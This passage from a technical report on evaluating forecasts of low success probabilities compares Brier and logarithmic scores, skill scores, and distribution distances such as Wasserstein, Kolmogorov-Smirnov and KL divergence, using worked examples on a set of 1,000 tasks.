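| Shuffled | 0.0129 | 0 | 0.0513 | −0.34 |
| Evenly spread | 0.280 | 0.0129 | 0.306 | −7.0 |
| Random | 0.295 | 0 | 0.333 | −7.7 |

The shuffled forecast loses exactly as much as the exact forecast gains. Its predictions vary by the same amount, but the variation is unrelated to the tasks, so all of it counts as calibration error. The evenly spread forecast has as much resolution as the exact one but scores nearly as badly as random numbers.

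Resolution does not depend on whether the predictions point in the right direction. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecast that always predicts the opposite of what happens, which has the highest possible resolution and a calibration error of 1. If the exact forecaster replaced every prediction s with 1 − s, its resolution would stay at 0.0129, but its Brier score would rise to 0.92.

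The split is also uninformative when no two predictions are the same, as Lane points out. Each group then holds one attempt, so f is either 0 or 1, the resolution equals the outcome variance and cancels it, and the "calibration error" is just the Brier score. (The table avoids this by using long-run success rates.) *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* describes a version that replaces groups with recalibrated predictions, for example from isotonic regression. The calibration error is then how much recalibration lowers the Brier score, and the resolution is how much lower the recalibrated predictions' Brier score is than the constant forecast's. With only 40 successes, though, isotonic regression partly fits noise, which inflates both terms.

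### The skill score and its limits

The skill score puts the base rate into the comparison:

Skill score = 1 − (Brier score) / (b(1 − b)).

The denominator is the Brier score for always predicting the base rate. A skill of 0 means no improvement on that forecast, a negative skill means a worse score, and a skill of 1 would require predicting every outcome with certainty. *More on verification of probability forecasts for football outcomes* (2021) explains that, under the decomposition, skill is resolution minus calibration error, as a fraction of the outcome variance. The MIRROR radiology results, for example, give a skill of about 0.04.

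Even the exact forecast has a skill score of only 0.34, because most of the variance in outcomes is chance that nobody could predict. If all 1,000 tasks had a success probability of 0.04, an exact forecaster would have a skill score of 0. Hoessly lists the belief that such a score means a useless model as a common misconception.

Pooling different kinds of tasks can also make skill easy to get. Hamill and Juras, in *Measuring forecast skill*, warn that many verification measures give forecasts undeserved credit when the base rate varies among the cases. Suppose the 900 hardest example tasks came from one benchmark, with a base rate of 0.01, and the other 100 came from an easier one, with a base rate of 0.31. A forecaster who knew only which benchmark each task came from would predict 0.01 or 0.31 and have a skill of 0.21, well over half that of the exact forecast. That credit is deserved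 only if someone needed a forecast to tell the benchmarks apart. Computing skill separately within each benchmark removes the credit.

A more basic problem is that the evaluator usually estimates the base rate from the same few successes. With one attempt at each of the 1,000 example tasks, the exact forecast's skill of 0.34 has a standard error of about 0.06. With 100 tasks in the same proportions, the standard error is about 0.2, and in the rare batch with no successes, the skill is undefined because its denominator is 0. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino, in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score*, concluded that for infrequent events it takes a few hundred forecasts with known outcomes to establish that a forecast is skilful. This is consistent with the example tasks, where the exact forecast's expected lead over the constant one reaches two standard errors at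 about 210 tasks.

Dividing by an estimated base rate also makes the score improper, and Gneiting and Raftery point out that this is generally true of skill scores even when the underlying score is proper. When successes are rare, batches with fewer successes have smaller denominators, so errors in those batches count for more, and a forecaster can raise the expected score by predicting a lower probability than they believe. For 100 tasks that each have a success probability of 0.04, the prediction with the highest expected skill is about 0.031, if batches with no successes are left out. For 1,000 tasks it is 0.039, in line with Murphy's result that this incentive fades as the number of forecasts grows. The plain difference between two Brier scores stays proper if the evaluator fixes the reference forecast in advance.

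In *The InterModel Vigorish as a lens for understanding (and quantifying) the value*, Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2024) build an alternative from the logarithmic score. They convert each forecast's average score into a weighted coin that is equally hard to predict. They then report the profit a bettor would make by knowing the better forecast's coin when the odds are set by the weaker one's. They present the result as comparable across datasets. For the example tasks, the constant forecast corresponds to a coin that lands on its likelier side 96 percent of the time, and the exact forecast to a coin that does so 97.9 percent of the time. The profit is 2 cents per dollar bet. Perfect foresight would earn only 4.2 cents, so readers need to know the index's ceiling when the base rate is low.

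### Errors near zero

Predicting 0.001 when the true probability is 0.01 adds 0.000081 to the expected Brier score. Predicting 0.509 when the true probability is 0.5 adds exactly the same amount, although the first prediction is too low by a factor of ten and the second error would hardly matter. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about 87 times as much as the second.

| True probability | Prediction | Added Brier score | Added logarithmic score (nats) | Itakura–Saito loss |
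|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.509 | 0.000081 | 0.00016 | 0.00016 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000081 | 0.0141 | 6.7 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0.071 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0000000081 | 0.00014 | 6.7 |

(The last column is a measure for very small probabilities, discussed below.)

The low forecast makes the 0.001 error on 900 tasks. Its expected Brier score is 0.3 percent higher than the exact forecast's, and both round to 0.0255. Its logarithmic score is 12 percent higher, at 0.114 compared with 0.102.

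When both forecasts are scored on the same outcomes, the Brier score usually ranks them correctly, but by a margin so small that a reader would dismiss it. The exact forecast gets the better Brier score whenever the hard tasks produce at least five successes, which happens about 95 percent of the time. It gets the better logarithmic score whenever they produce at least four, which happens 98 percent of the time. If the forecasts are scored on separate batches of tasks, noise hides the difference in their Brier scores.

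In *The problem with the Brier score*, Jewson (2018) argues that forecasters should abandon the score. If an event has a probability of 0.1, a forecast of 0 gets a better Brier score on average than a forecast of 0.25. If the probability is 1 in 1,000, a forecast of 0 still beats one of 1 in 400. Jewson considers this plainly wrong, since a forecast of 0 rules out something that does happen, and recommends the likelihood, which ranks forecasts in the same order as the logarithmic score. Jewson adds that the likelihood is higher for the 0.25 forecast in every sample. That isn't quite right, because in a sample with no events it is higher for the forecast of 0. When the probability is 1 in 1,000, there is a 61 percent chance that 500 attempts produce no event.

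The logarithmic score becomes infinite if a task with a prediction of 0 succeeds or one with a prediction of 1 fails, and it stays infinite however good the other predictions are. The always-zero forecast gets an infinite score almost at once. The evenly spread forecast gets one in about a quarter of passes through the example tasks, because it predicts exactly 0 for one task and exactly 1 for another. If the forecaster moves those two predictions slightly inward, the expected score is 0.88, compared with 0.168 for the constant forecast and 1.0 for the random one.

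An infinite penalty is defensible when a forecaster called a success impossible, but less so when the grader made a mistake. Lane warns that a few wrong labels can cause major problems for the logarithmic score. If a grader wrongly passes one attempt that had a prediction of 0.00001, the error adds 11.5 nats, or 0.0115 to the average over 1,000 attempts. That is nearly as much as the low forecast's tenfold error on 900 tasks adds. The same mistake adds at most 0.001 to the Brier score. Evaluators can limit the damage by raising predictions below some minimum to that minimum, but the penalty then depends on the minimum they choose. The always-zero forecast would have a logarithmic score of 0.28 with a minimum of 0.001 and 0.37 with a minimum of 0.0001.

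The logarithmic score also becomes less sensitive to errors when probabilities are very small. In the table, the penalty for the same tenfold underestimate is a hundred times smaller at 0.0001 than at 0.01. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, faced this problem with outputs that had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, p/s − ln(p/s) − 1, which depends only on the ratio of the true probability p to the estimate s. They could compare the two directly because they had measured the true probabilities with about four billion random samples per setting. The loss is undefined for an estimate of 0, so they first fitted a curve to each method's estimates, using the true probabilities.

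Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody has those true probabilities in practice. Their loss weights an error at probability level t by 1/(t + ε)^α, where the small constant ε keeps the penalty finite at 0 and α sets how quickly the weight grows near 0. Without ε, α = 0 gives squared error and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. For small probabilities, the logarithmic score behaves like this loss with α = 1.

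The score also penalizes an underestimate more than an overestimate by the same factor when α is above 1.5, and less when α is below 1.5. The logarithmic score has an α below 1.5. In the table, it penalizes a tenfold overestimate five times as much as a tenfold underestimate, which may surprise people who choose it to punish predictions that are too low. In Parulekar and Liu's experiments, their new estimator usually did better under roughly symmetric penalties, but an older method that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more.

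### Matching the score to the decision

Suppose an operator uses a forecast to decide whether to attempt a task, and an attempt costs a fraction c of what a success is worth. The operator should try only if the true success probability p is above c. A prediction s that is too low changes the decision only when c lies between s and p. The operator then skips a worthwhile attempt and loses, on average, p − c of the value of a success. Adding up this loss with equal weight over all c from 0 to 1 gives (p − s)²/2, half the squared error. The same result holds for predictions that are too high.

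The Brier score is therefore an average over decisions in which every cost ratio is equally likely. Gneiting and Raftery show that the logarithmic score weights the same losses by 1/(c(1 − c)), where c is the cost ratio, so a ratio of 0.01 counts about 25 times as much as a ratio of 0.5. Under equal weighting, the Brier score's ranking in Jewson's example looks less like a mistake. A forecast of 0 misleads operators whose cost ratio is below 0.1, while a forecast of 0.25 misleads those between 0.1 and 0.25, which is a wider range.

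So the logarithmic score is suitable when a success is worth many attempts. The low forecast leads to wrong choices only when a success is worth between 100 and 1,000 attempts. With c = 0.005, an operator using that forecast would skip all 900 hard tasks and give up a net value of 4.5 successes. With c = 0.1, the exact and low forecasts lead to the same choices, so it is appropriate that their Brier scores are nearly equal.

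An operator who knows the cost ratio can measure the loss directly. At c = 0.1, the constant and always-zero forecasts both lead the operator to attempt nothing, which gives up a net value of 21 successes from the 100 easier tasks. The evenly spread forecast leads the operator to attempt those tasks and 800 of the hard ones, which wastes the value of 72 successes. Despite its good ranking, this forecast loses more at this threshold than never trying. When the operator knows only a plausible range of cost ratios, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proposes averaging the loss over that range, which avoids giving weight to decisions nobody will face.

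Often the forecaster can't foresee what decisions the forecasts will inform. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) recommends always including the logarithmic score in an evaluation, partly because it has a direct interpretation in terms of probability and information. When successes are rare, it makes sense to report the Brier skill score as well, because a few grading errors can dominate the logarithmic score.

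Missing a success can do so much harm that people prefer forecasts that are deliberately too high. A forecast-verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives fog at airports as an example, and suggests that the hit rate may then be more useful than a squared-error score. But the hit rate counts only the cases where the event happened, so a forecaster can get a perfect one by predicting success every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that selecting cases by their outcome is incompatible with the theory behind forecast evaluation, and recommends proper scores with extra weight on extreme events instead. Airport staff who are worried about fog can also act at a lower predicted probability, without asking the forecaster to exaggerate.

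## How is the distance between predicted and observed distributions measured?

An evaluator may care less about particular tasks than about the collection as a whole. A benchmark builder, for instance, may want to know what share of the tasks a system almost never completes and what share it usually completes. For that purpose, the predictions only need to have the same distribution as the observed success rates, regardless of which prediction belongs to which task.

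Comparing distributions is different from checking calibration, and it can't distinguish between some very different forecasts. The exact and shuffled forecasts contain the same 1,000 values, so both have zero distance from the distribution of true success probabilities on any measure, even though the shuffled forecast assigns most of its high values to the wrong tasks. The evenly spread and random forecasts are both uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, apart from some chance variation in the random one.

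The distances below compare predictions with the true success probabilities of the example tasks. In practice, an evaluator knows only the observed success rates, and a small number of attempts per task distorts their distribution.

### Distances between cumulative curves

Let F(x) be the share of tasks with a success probability of at most x, and G(x) the share with a prediction of at most x. Plotted against x, both rise from 0 to 1. For the example tasks, F jumps to 0.90 at x = 0.01, to 0.98 at 0.20 and to 1 at 0.75. For the constant forecast, G jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0.04. For uniform predictions, G is a diagonal line.

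The Wasserstein-1 distance is the area between the two curves:

W₁ = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

For the constant forecast, the gap is 0.90 between x = 0.01 and x = 0.04, then 0.10 up to x = 0.20, then 0.02 up to x = 0.75. The areas are 0.027, 0.016 and 0.011, which add up to 0.054, compared with 0.460 for uniform predictions.

If there are as many predictions as success probabilities, sorting gives the same answer. The evaluator sorts both lists from lowest to highest, pairs them off and averages the gaps:

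W₁ = (1/N) Σ |s₍ᵢ₎ − p₍ᵢ₎|

Here s₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest prediction and p₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest success probability. The constant forecast has 900 gaps of 0.03, 80 of 0.16 and 20 of 0.71, and their average is again 0.054. Because the distance is an average of gaps, it has the same units as the predictions. *Probabilistic Repair Logistics Modeling for Utility-Scale PV Inverter Fleets Using Event-Driven Simulation* (Wei, Zhang and Tian, 2026) uses the sorted form to compare simulated and real repair times for solar-power equipment, and gives the distance in days.

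W₁ is also called the earth mover's distance. If the two distributions are heaps of earth, W₁ is the least work needed to reshape one into the other, where work is the amount of earth moved multiplied by the distance it travels. W₁ is never smaller than the difference between the two means. Uniform predictions have a mean of 0.50 and the true probabilities have a mean of 0.04, so nearly all of the uniform predictions' W₁ of 0.460 comes from being too high overall. The constant forecast has the right mean, so its W₁ of 0.054 comes entirely from having no spread.

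The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the same two curves:

KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|, over all x

The constant forecast has a KS distance of 0.90, because at any x from 0.01 to just below 0.04, F is 0.90 and G is 0. Uniform predictions have a KS distance of 0.89, because at x = 0.01, F is 0.90 and G is 0.01. The uniform predictions therefore score slightly better, even though they are too high by 0.46 on average, while the constant forecast has the right average and is off by 0.054. This happens because KS distance depends on how much of the distribution is on the wrong side of some point, but not on how far away it is. For the same reason, every constant forecast above 0.01 and up to 0.20 has a KS distance of 0.90.

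The problem is worst when many rates have almost the same value. The low forecast, which gives the 900 hardest tasks 0.001 instead of 0.01 and is right about the rest, also has a KS distance of 0.90. A forecast that gave those tasks 0.0100001 would have the same KS distance, even though its W₁ would be about 0.0000001.

Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, compare ten measures of this kind and note that KS doesn't change under any increasing transformation of the axis. For example, converting every probability to a logarithm or to log-odds changes W₁ but not KS. This is convenient when there is no reason to prefer one scale. For success rates, though, a gap between 0.01 and 0.04 usually matters less than one between 0.01 and 0.60, and no measure with this property can reflect that difference.

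### Squaring the gaps

Squaring the vertical gap before adding it up gives a distance of the Cramér–von Mises type. Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013), in *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, call this version the integrated quadratic distance:

IQ = ∫ (F(x) − G(x))² dx

IQ is 0.026 for the constant forecast and 0.280 for uniform predictions, the same order as W₁. But squaring shrinks small gaps, and when successes are rare, the gaps at the upper end are always small because so few tasks are there. For example, a forecast of 0.01 for every task is right about the 900 hardest tasks and misses all 100 easier ones. Its IQ is 0.0021, lower than the low forecast's 0.0073, but its W₁ is 0.030, higher than the low forecast's 0.0081. Someone looking for the few tasks a system can do would want the order given by W₁.

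The classical Cramér–von Mises statistic also squares the gap, but it averages over the reference distribution instead of over the whole axis. Nine tenths of the weight then falls on x = 0.01, and the statistic behaves much like KS, with values of 0.73 for the constant forecast and 0.76 for uniform predictions.

The Wasserstein-2 distance squares the horizontal gaps instead, meaning the distances between sorted values:

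W₂ = √[(1/N) Σ (s₍ᵢ₎ − p₍ᵢ₎)²]

Squared W₂ gives large displacements more weight than W₁ does. The 20 best tasks in the example contribute 26 percent of the constant forecast's W₁ but 78 percent of its squared W₂, since each is 0.71 away from its prediction. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a general bound that implies squared W₂ can't exceed W₁ on a scale from 0 to 1.

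The main attraction of W₂ is that its square splits exactly into parts. Yang and Chen (2026), in *Wasserstein Target Diagram for Model Evaluation*, build a chart on this split:

W₂² = (difference of means)² + W₂² after shifting both distributions to mean 0

The second term is the difference in shape. For uniform predictions, W₂² is 0.280, with 0.212 from the difference of means and 0.068 from shape. For the constant forecast, W₂² is 0.0129, all from shape. Yang and Chen also cite a further split of the shape term into a difference in standard deviation and a remainder. For uniform predictions these are 0.031 and 0.038, so shifting and rescaling the predictions to the right mean and standard deviation would still leave them with the wrong shape.

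Researchers who simulate human behaviour with language models use similar diagnostics. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) separates mean mismatch from dispersion mismatch because changing a model can reduce its average bias while leaving it unable to reproduce how much people vary.

### Distances between bins

Other measures compare the share of each distribution that falls into each bin. Let t_b be the share of tasks whose true success probability is in bin b, and g_b the share whose predicted probability is in bin b. With ten equal-width bins, 0.90 of the true probabilities fall in the first bin, 0.08 in the third (from 0.2 to 0.3) and 0.02 in the eighth (from 0.7 to 0.8). The constant forecast puts all predictions in the first bin, and uniform predictions put a tenth in each.

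The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |t_b − g_b|

The total variation distance is the share of the predicted distribution that would have to change bins to match the true one. It is 0.10 for the constant forecast, which puts the 100 easier tasks in the wrong bin, and 0.80 for the uniform predictions. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) recommends that banks use the overlap, which is one minus this distance, because people without statistical training can understand it. The overlap with the true distribution is 90 percent for the constant forecast and 20 percent for the uniform predictions.

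The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses ratios:

KL(true to forecast) = Σ t_b ln(t_b / g_b)

Bins where t_b is 0 contribute nothing. If t_b is positive and g_b is 0, the bin's term is infinite, just as the logarithmic score is infinite when a forecaster assigns probability 0 to an event that happens. The constant forecast has no predictions in the third and eighth bins, so its KL divergence is infinite, compared with 1.93 for uniform predictions. The constant forecast therefore ranks below uniform predictions on this measure, although it has nine tenths of the tasks in the right bin.

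KL divergence also depends on direction, so swapping its two arguments in code reverses the conclusion. Measured from the forecast to the true distribution, the divergence is only 0.105 for the constant forecast but infinite for the uniform predictions, because seven of their bins contain no tasks.

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, m_b = (t_b + g_b)/2:

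JS = ½ KL(true to average) + ½ KL(forecast to average)

The average of the two distributions is positive wherever either one is, so JS divergence is always finite. Its maximum is ln 2, about 0.69. It is 0.036 for the constant forecast and 0.44 for uniform predictions.

| Predictions | W₁ | W₂ | KS | IQ | TV | KL, true to forecast | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
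| Low | 0.0081 | 0.0085 | 0.90 | 0.0073 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant | 0.054 | 0.114 | 0.90 | 0.026 | 0.10 | Infinite | 0.036 |
| 0.09 for the 900 hardest, otherwise exact | 0.072 | 0.076 | 0.90 | 0.065 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evenly spread, random | 0.460 | 0.529 | 0.89 | 0.280 | 0.80 | 1.93 | 0.44 |

(TV, KL and JS use ten equal-width bins, and the figures for the random forecast are approximate.)

In the fourth row, the forecaster moves the predictions for the 900 hardest tasks from 0.01 to 0.09. These predictions all stay in the first bin, so TV, KL and JS remain 0, even though the forecast now implies 112 successes per thousand attempts instead of 40. Measured by W₁, this forecast is further from the truth than the constant forecast.

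Using finer bins can also reverse which forecast scores better, even when the predictions and true probabilities stay the same. With a hundred bins of width 0.01, the constant forecast shares no bin with the true probabilities, so its TV is 1, the maximum. Uniform predictions have a little mass in every bin, so their TV is lower, at 0.97.

Even with well-chosen bins, TV and KL divergence ignore how far apart the bins are. Suppose a forecaster is right about every task except 100 of the hardest, and predicts a success probability of 0.11 for each of those. TV is 0.10, KL divergence is 0.106 and W₁ is 0.010. If the forecaster predicts 0.95 for them instead, TV and KL divergence stay the same, but W₁ rises to 0.094. *The Earth Moves, But So Does the Bias* (Hung, 2026) makes the same argument for political opinion, where a shift to the next point on a left-right scale is a smaller change than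 a shift across the whole scale.

### Keeping Kullback-Leibler finite

A common remedy for empty bins is to mix a small amount of a uniform distribution into the data. In *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026) compared the answers of AI systems with those of people in surveys and economic games. For a survey question whose seven options had no natural distance between them, they used KL divergence after mixing 1 percent of a uniform distribution into every distribution.

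Spread evenly over ten bins, a 1 percent share puts at least 0.001 in each. The constant forecast's KL divergence falls from infinity to 0.32, which is now better than the uniform predictions' 1.87, as it should be. But the result depends heavily on the share chosen. With 0.1 percent it would be 0.55, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.23. Below a share of one billionth, the constant forecast would again score worse than the uniform predictions. Evaluators should therefore report any constant they add, even a tiny one meant only to prevent division by zero.

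Saxena and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect. Their economic games had numerical answers, so they measured distance with W₁ and used KL as a check. They compared language models with "decision models", which return a probability for every option instead of writing out an answer. The leading decision models were significantly closer to the human answers in 79 of 80 comparisons by W₁ and in all 80 by KL. Saxena and colleagues explain that KL heavily penalises bins in which a model gave no answers, which favours models that spread their probability widely. KL would likewise favour a forecaster of rare successes who scatters a few predictions over the whole range.

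Banks have long used the population stability index to check whether their current customers resemble the ones they built a credit model for. The index is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so it is infinite if a group is empty in only one of the two populations. Under a widely used rule, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one.

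du Pisanie and colleagues criticise such fixed limits, because the values that chance produces depend on the sample size and the number of groups. They describe a simple simulation instead. The analyst draws many samples of the actual size from the original distribution, computes the index for each, and takes the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. For samples of 1,000 from the example distribution, that value is about 0.006, far below the rule's 0.1. With samples of 100, the group at 0.75 is empty 13 percent of the time. The index is then infinite in more than 5 percent of samples, and no finite value can serve as the limit.

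### How large is a large distance?

A raw distance has no universal threshold. After Wei and colleagues tuned their simulation, the W₁ between simulated and real repair times was 53.3 days. Repairs took 216 days on average and ranged from 1 to 690 days. Whether 53.3 is a good result depends partly on the sample size, which was only 43 repairs. Two random samples of 43 from the observed repair times would differ by roughly 40 days on average, so much of the distance could be chance.

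A fixed limit on W₁ fails when successes are rare, even though probabilities have no units. A forecast of 0 for every task has a W₁ equal to the base rate, which is 0.040 for the example tasks. A limit of 0.05 would accept that forecast and reject the constant forecast, which has a W₁ of 0.054. If the base rate were 0.004, the always-zero forecast would have a W₁ of 0.004 and look excellent. The single value with the lowest W₁ is the median success probability, which is 0.01 here and gives a W₁ of 0.030. A forecast with a higher W₁ is worse by this measure than predicting 0.01 for every task.

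The measured distance can also be compared with the distance that chance alone would produce, which researchers often estimate by splitting real data in half. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) did this for two questionnaires before comparing human answers with simulated ones. Random halves of the human data were typically 0.05 apart on one questionnaire (95 percent range 0.02 to 0.09) and 0.03 apart on the other (0.01 to 0.05). A distance of 0.07 could therefore easily be due to chance on the first questionnaire but would be a clear mismatch on the second.

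This works only if the samples are the right size. *GEMCo* (2026) compared 86 artificial counselling conversations with 124 real ones by JS divergence. Halves of the real set have only 62 conversations each, so they differ more by chance than sets of 86 and 124 would, which makes the limit too lenient. The study therefore also drew pairs of samples of 86 and 124 from the real conversations, with replacement. Uneven sizes can also distort comparisons between groups. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) points out that even a perfect simulator has a TV above zero against a small group of survey respondents, so small groups look harder to simulate unless the evaluator corrects for size.

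If there is a fitted model, the evaluator can draw the reference samples from it. Kettlewell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *ZINBGT*, did this with data on gene activity in single cells, where most counts are zero. They fitted a distribution to each gene's counts and measured the W₁ between the fit and the data. Then they drew bootstrap samples of the same size from the fitted distribution, measured each sample's W₁ from the fit, and recorded the proportion of samples with a larger distance than the real data. The raw distance was a poor guide to bad fits because it rose with a gene's average activity, but the bootstrap proportion depended on activity much less.

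The method used for the ECE also works for predicted success probabilities. The evaluator uses each task's predicted probability to simulate as many attempts as were actually made, then checks where the real distance falls among the simulated distances. For the exact forecast with ten attempts at each example task, the simulated W₁ is about 0.024. An evaluator who measured 0.024 between the exact forecast and real observed rates would therefore have no evidence of an error, even though 0.024 is nearly half the constant forecast's true distance.

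Hung proposes a permutation test for two independent samples. The test pools the samples, shuffles the group labels many times without changing the group sizes, and recomputes W₁ after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of arrangements, including the original, whose W₁ is at least as large as the original's. In Hung's simulations, the false positive rate was between 4.4 and 5.1 percent at a nominal level of 5 percent. Predictions and success rates for the same tasks are not independent samples, so simulating attempts is a better way to test them.

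A bootstrap confidence interval, which many researchers report instead, can lie well above zero even when the underlying distributions are identical, as Hung shows. The bootstrap resamples two sets of data that already differ by chance, so the resampled distances gather around a value that is too high.

With a large enough sample, these tests, like the test-based calibration error, can find statistically significant differences that are too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a bank has 100,000 customers, and the share of men rises from 50 percent to 50.5 percent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15 percent, although few bankers would consider the change important. Kettlewell and colleagues likewise found that many of the genes with the most extreme bootstrap results had fits close enough for the study's purposes.

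With small samples, by contrast, a test can miss a sizable error. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) gives language models 448 problems that each call for a random outcome, such as a draw from a named distribution or a possible output of a short program. A model passes a problem if a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test fails to reject its 100 answers against 10,000 true samples, at a very lenient p-value limit of 0.0001. No model tested passed more than 40 percent of the problems. But at these sample sizes, a model passes if its cumulative curve stays within about 0.22 of the true one. Abaskohi and colleagues also report W₁ as a number of standard deviations above its permutation average. This makes problems with different units comparable, but the number grows with the sample size even if the model's error stays the same.

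In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) report W₁ and KL alongside pass rates for a similar experiment with 1,000 samples per distribution. They describe the expected W₁ of independent samples as a fixed mismatch plus a sampling error that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so more data brings W₁ closer to the real mismatch.

Sometimes the application sets a limit below which a distance doesn't matter. Rolph, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shower shapes and data-driven simulation studies*, fitted curves to the spread of energy in a particle detector made of crystal bars. The median W₁ was about 1 millimetre across the detector and 2.6 millimetres along it, much less than the width of a bar, so the detector couldn't have resolved the difference. For success rates, a comparable limit might be the smallest change in probability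 that would alter how many attempts someone gives a task.

### Which measure suits rates near zero

W₁ is the best default for success rates that pile up near zero. It needs no bins, so it distinguishes 0.01 from 0.09, and it stays finite when a forecast leaves part of the range empty. Small shifts in the pile change W₁ only slightly, while KS can jump from 0 to 0.90. The few tasks with high success rates count in proportion to their number and distance, whereas under IQ their contribution vanishes. The main weakness of W₁ here is that it measures differences, not ratios, so the low forecast's tenfold error adds only 0.0081. An evaluator who cares about such errors can transform the scale first. Kettlewell and colleagues took the logarithm of one plus the count, but that would barely change probabilities below 1. For success rates, the natural choice is the logarithm of the probability itself,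 with zeros replaced by some minimum value.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues give a serious reason to prefer IQ for ranking forecasts on small samples. They call a distance proper if, on average over samples of a given size, no forecast comes closer to the sample than the true distribution does. IQ and KL are proper at every sample size, but W₁ and KS are proper only in the limit of large samples. For example, with one observation from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a forecast that puts all its probability at 0.5 has an expected W₁ of 1/4, while the true distribution has 1/3. In their simulations, forecasts with too little spread kept this advantage for samples of up to 25.

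The same thing happens with rare successes. Suppose an evaluator draws some of the example tasks at random and learns their exact success probabilities. With up to 12 tasks, a forecast of 0.01 for every task has a lower expected W₁ than the true distribution. With 13 or more, the true distribution does better, and with 1,000 its expected W₁ is about 0.003, compared with 0.030 for the constant forecast. The objection therefore matters for small groups of tasks but not much for a large benchmark. For a small group, IQ is the safer way to choose between forecasters, even though it gives so little weight to the easier tasks.

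KS is more defensible as a test than as a way to rank forecasts, and Thorarinsdottir and colleagues limit their reservations about it to ranking. However, its usual p-values assume continuous data, and success rates from a few attempts contain many ties. Zhao and colleagues switched to a chi-squared test for discrete distributions, and simulating attempts would also give valid p-values. The vertical gap used in KS can also be useful if the evaluator picks the point in advance. For example, an operator who will attempt only tasks with more than a 10 percent chance of success needs to know how many there are. The true number is 100, while the constant forecast implies 0 and the uniform predictions imply 900. The gap at that cut-off is 0.10 for the constant forecast and 0.80 for the uniform predictions, so the constant forecast does much better there, although the largest gaps are almost equal.

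TV and JS are more suitable when the categories have no order, such as the reasons attempts failed. KL is appropriate when leaving out a possibility is the error that matters most. For example, the constant forecast implies that no task has a success probability above 0.1, but 100 tasks do. Someone who used that forecast to decide whether a system could ever do anything dangerous would be badly misled, so KL's infinite penalty might be appropriate.

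## What do a few attempts per task hide about success rates near zero?

Evaluators have to use observed success rates to measure the distance between distributions, often with very few attempts per task. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which uses ten runs on each of 500 tasks, criticises other work on AI agents for relying too often on a single run.

Suppose a task has success probability p and succeeds in x of k attempts. Its observed rate r = x/k varies around p with a variance of p(1 − p)/k. Across a whole set of tasks, the observed rates have a variance of

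Var(r) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]/k.

The first term comes from real differences between tasks and the second from chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls them data variance and prediction variance. More attempts per task reduce only the second. For the example tasks, the first term is 0.0129 and the second is 0.0255/k. The table shows how the number of attempts affects the observed rates and their Wasserstein-1 (W₁) and Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distances from the exact forecast.

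| Attempts per task | Chance as a share of the variance | Tasks with no success | W₁ | KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 960 | 0.042 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 28% | 882 | 0.020 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 16% | 823 | 0.024 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2% | 329 | 0.010 | 0.33 |

A perfect forecast therefore looks wrong by either distance. With five attempts per task, 88 percent of the tasks have no successes, so their observed success rate is exactly 0. The forecast never predicts exactly 0, so the KS distance is 0.88.

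Oddly, W₁ is higher with ten attempts than with five. With five attempts, 47 of the 80 tasks with a true success probability of 0.20 get some other observed rate, but 43 of the hardest tasks succeed exactly once and get a rate of 0.20. These errors nearly cancel, so the number of tasks observed at 0.20 is almost right, even though more than half of them have a true success probability of 0.01. With ten attempts, most of the hard tasks that succeed at all get a rate of 0.10, where the true distribution has no tasks.

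The number of attempts needed depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers the average score on questions drawn from a larger pool. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance of that average falls by half with four attempts per question instead of one, by five ninths with six, and by no more than two thirds with any number. The example tasks have almost the same ratio of chance variation to real variation, so the same figures apply to their base rate. To estimate an average, it's better to add tasks than to make more than a handful of attempts at each. But for a single task with a success probability of 0.01, it takes about 2,500 attempts to get the standard error down to a fifth of that probability.

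### Comparing like with like

Comparing predictions directly with observed rates can also favor the wrong forecast. With five attempts per task, the exact forecast has a W₁ of 0.020, while the low forecast, which gives the 900 hardest tasks 0.001 instead of 0.01, has a W₁ of 0.012. A forecast that gives those 900 tasks a probability of 0 and is right about the rest scores best, with a W₁ of 0.011 and a KS distance of only 0.02. Most hard tasks have an observed rate of 0, so predictions for them score better the closer they are to 0.

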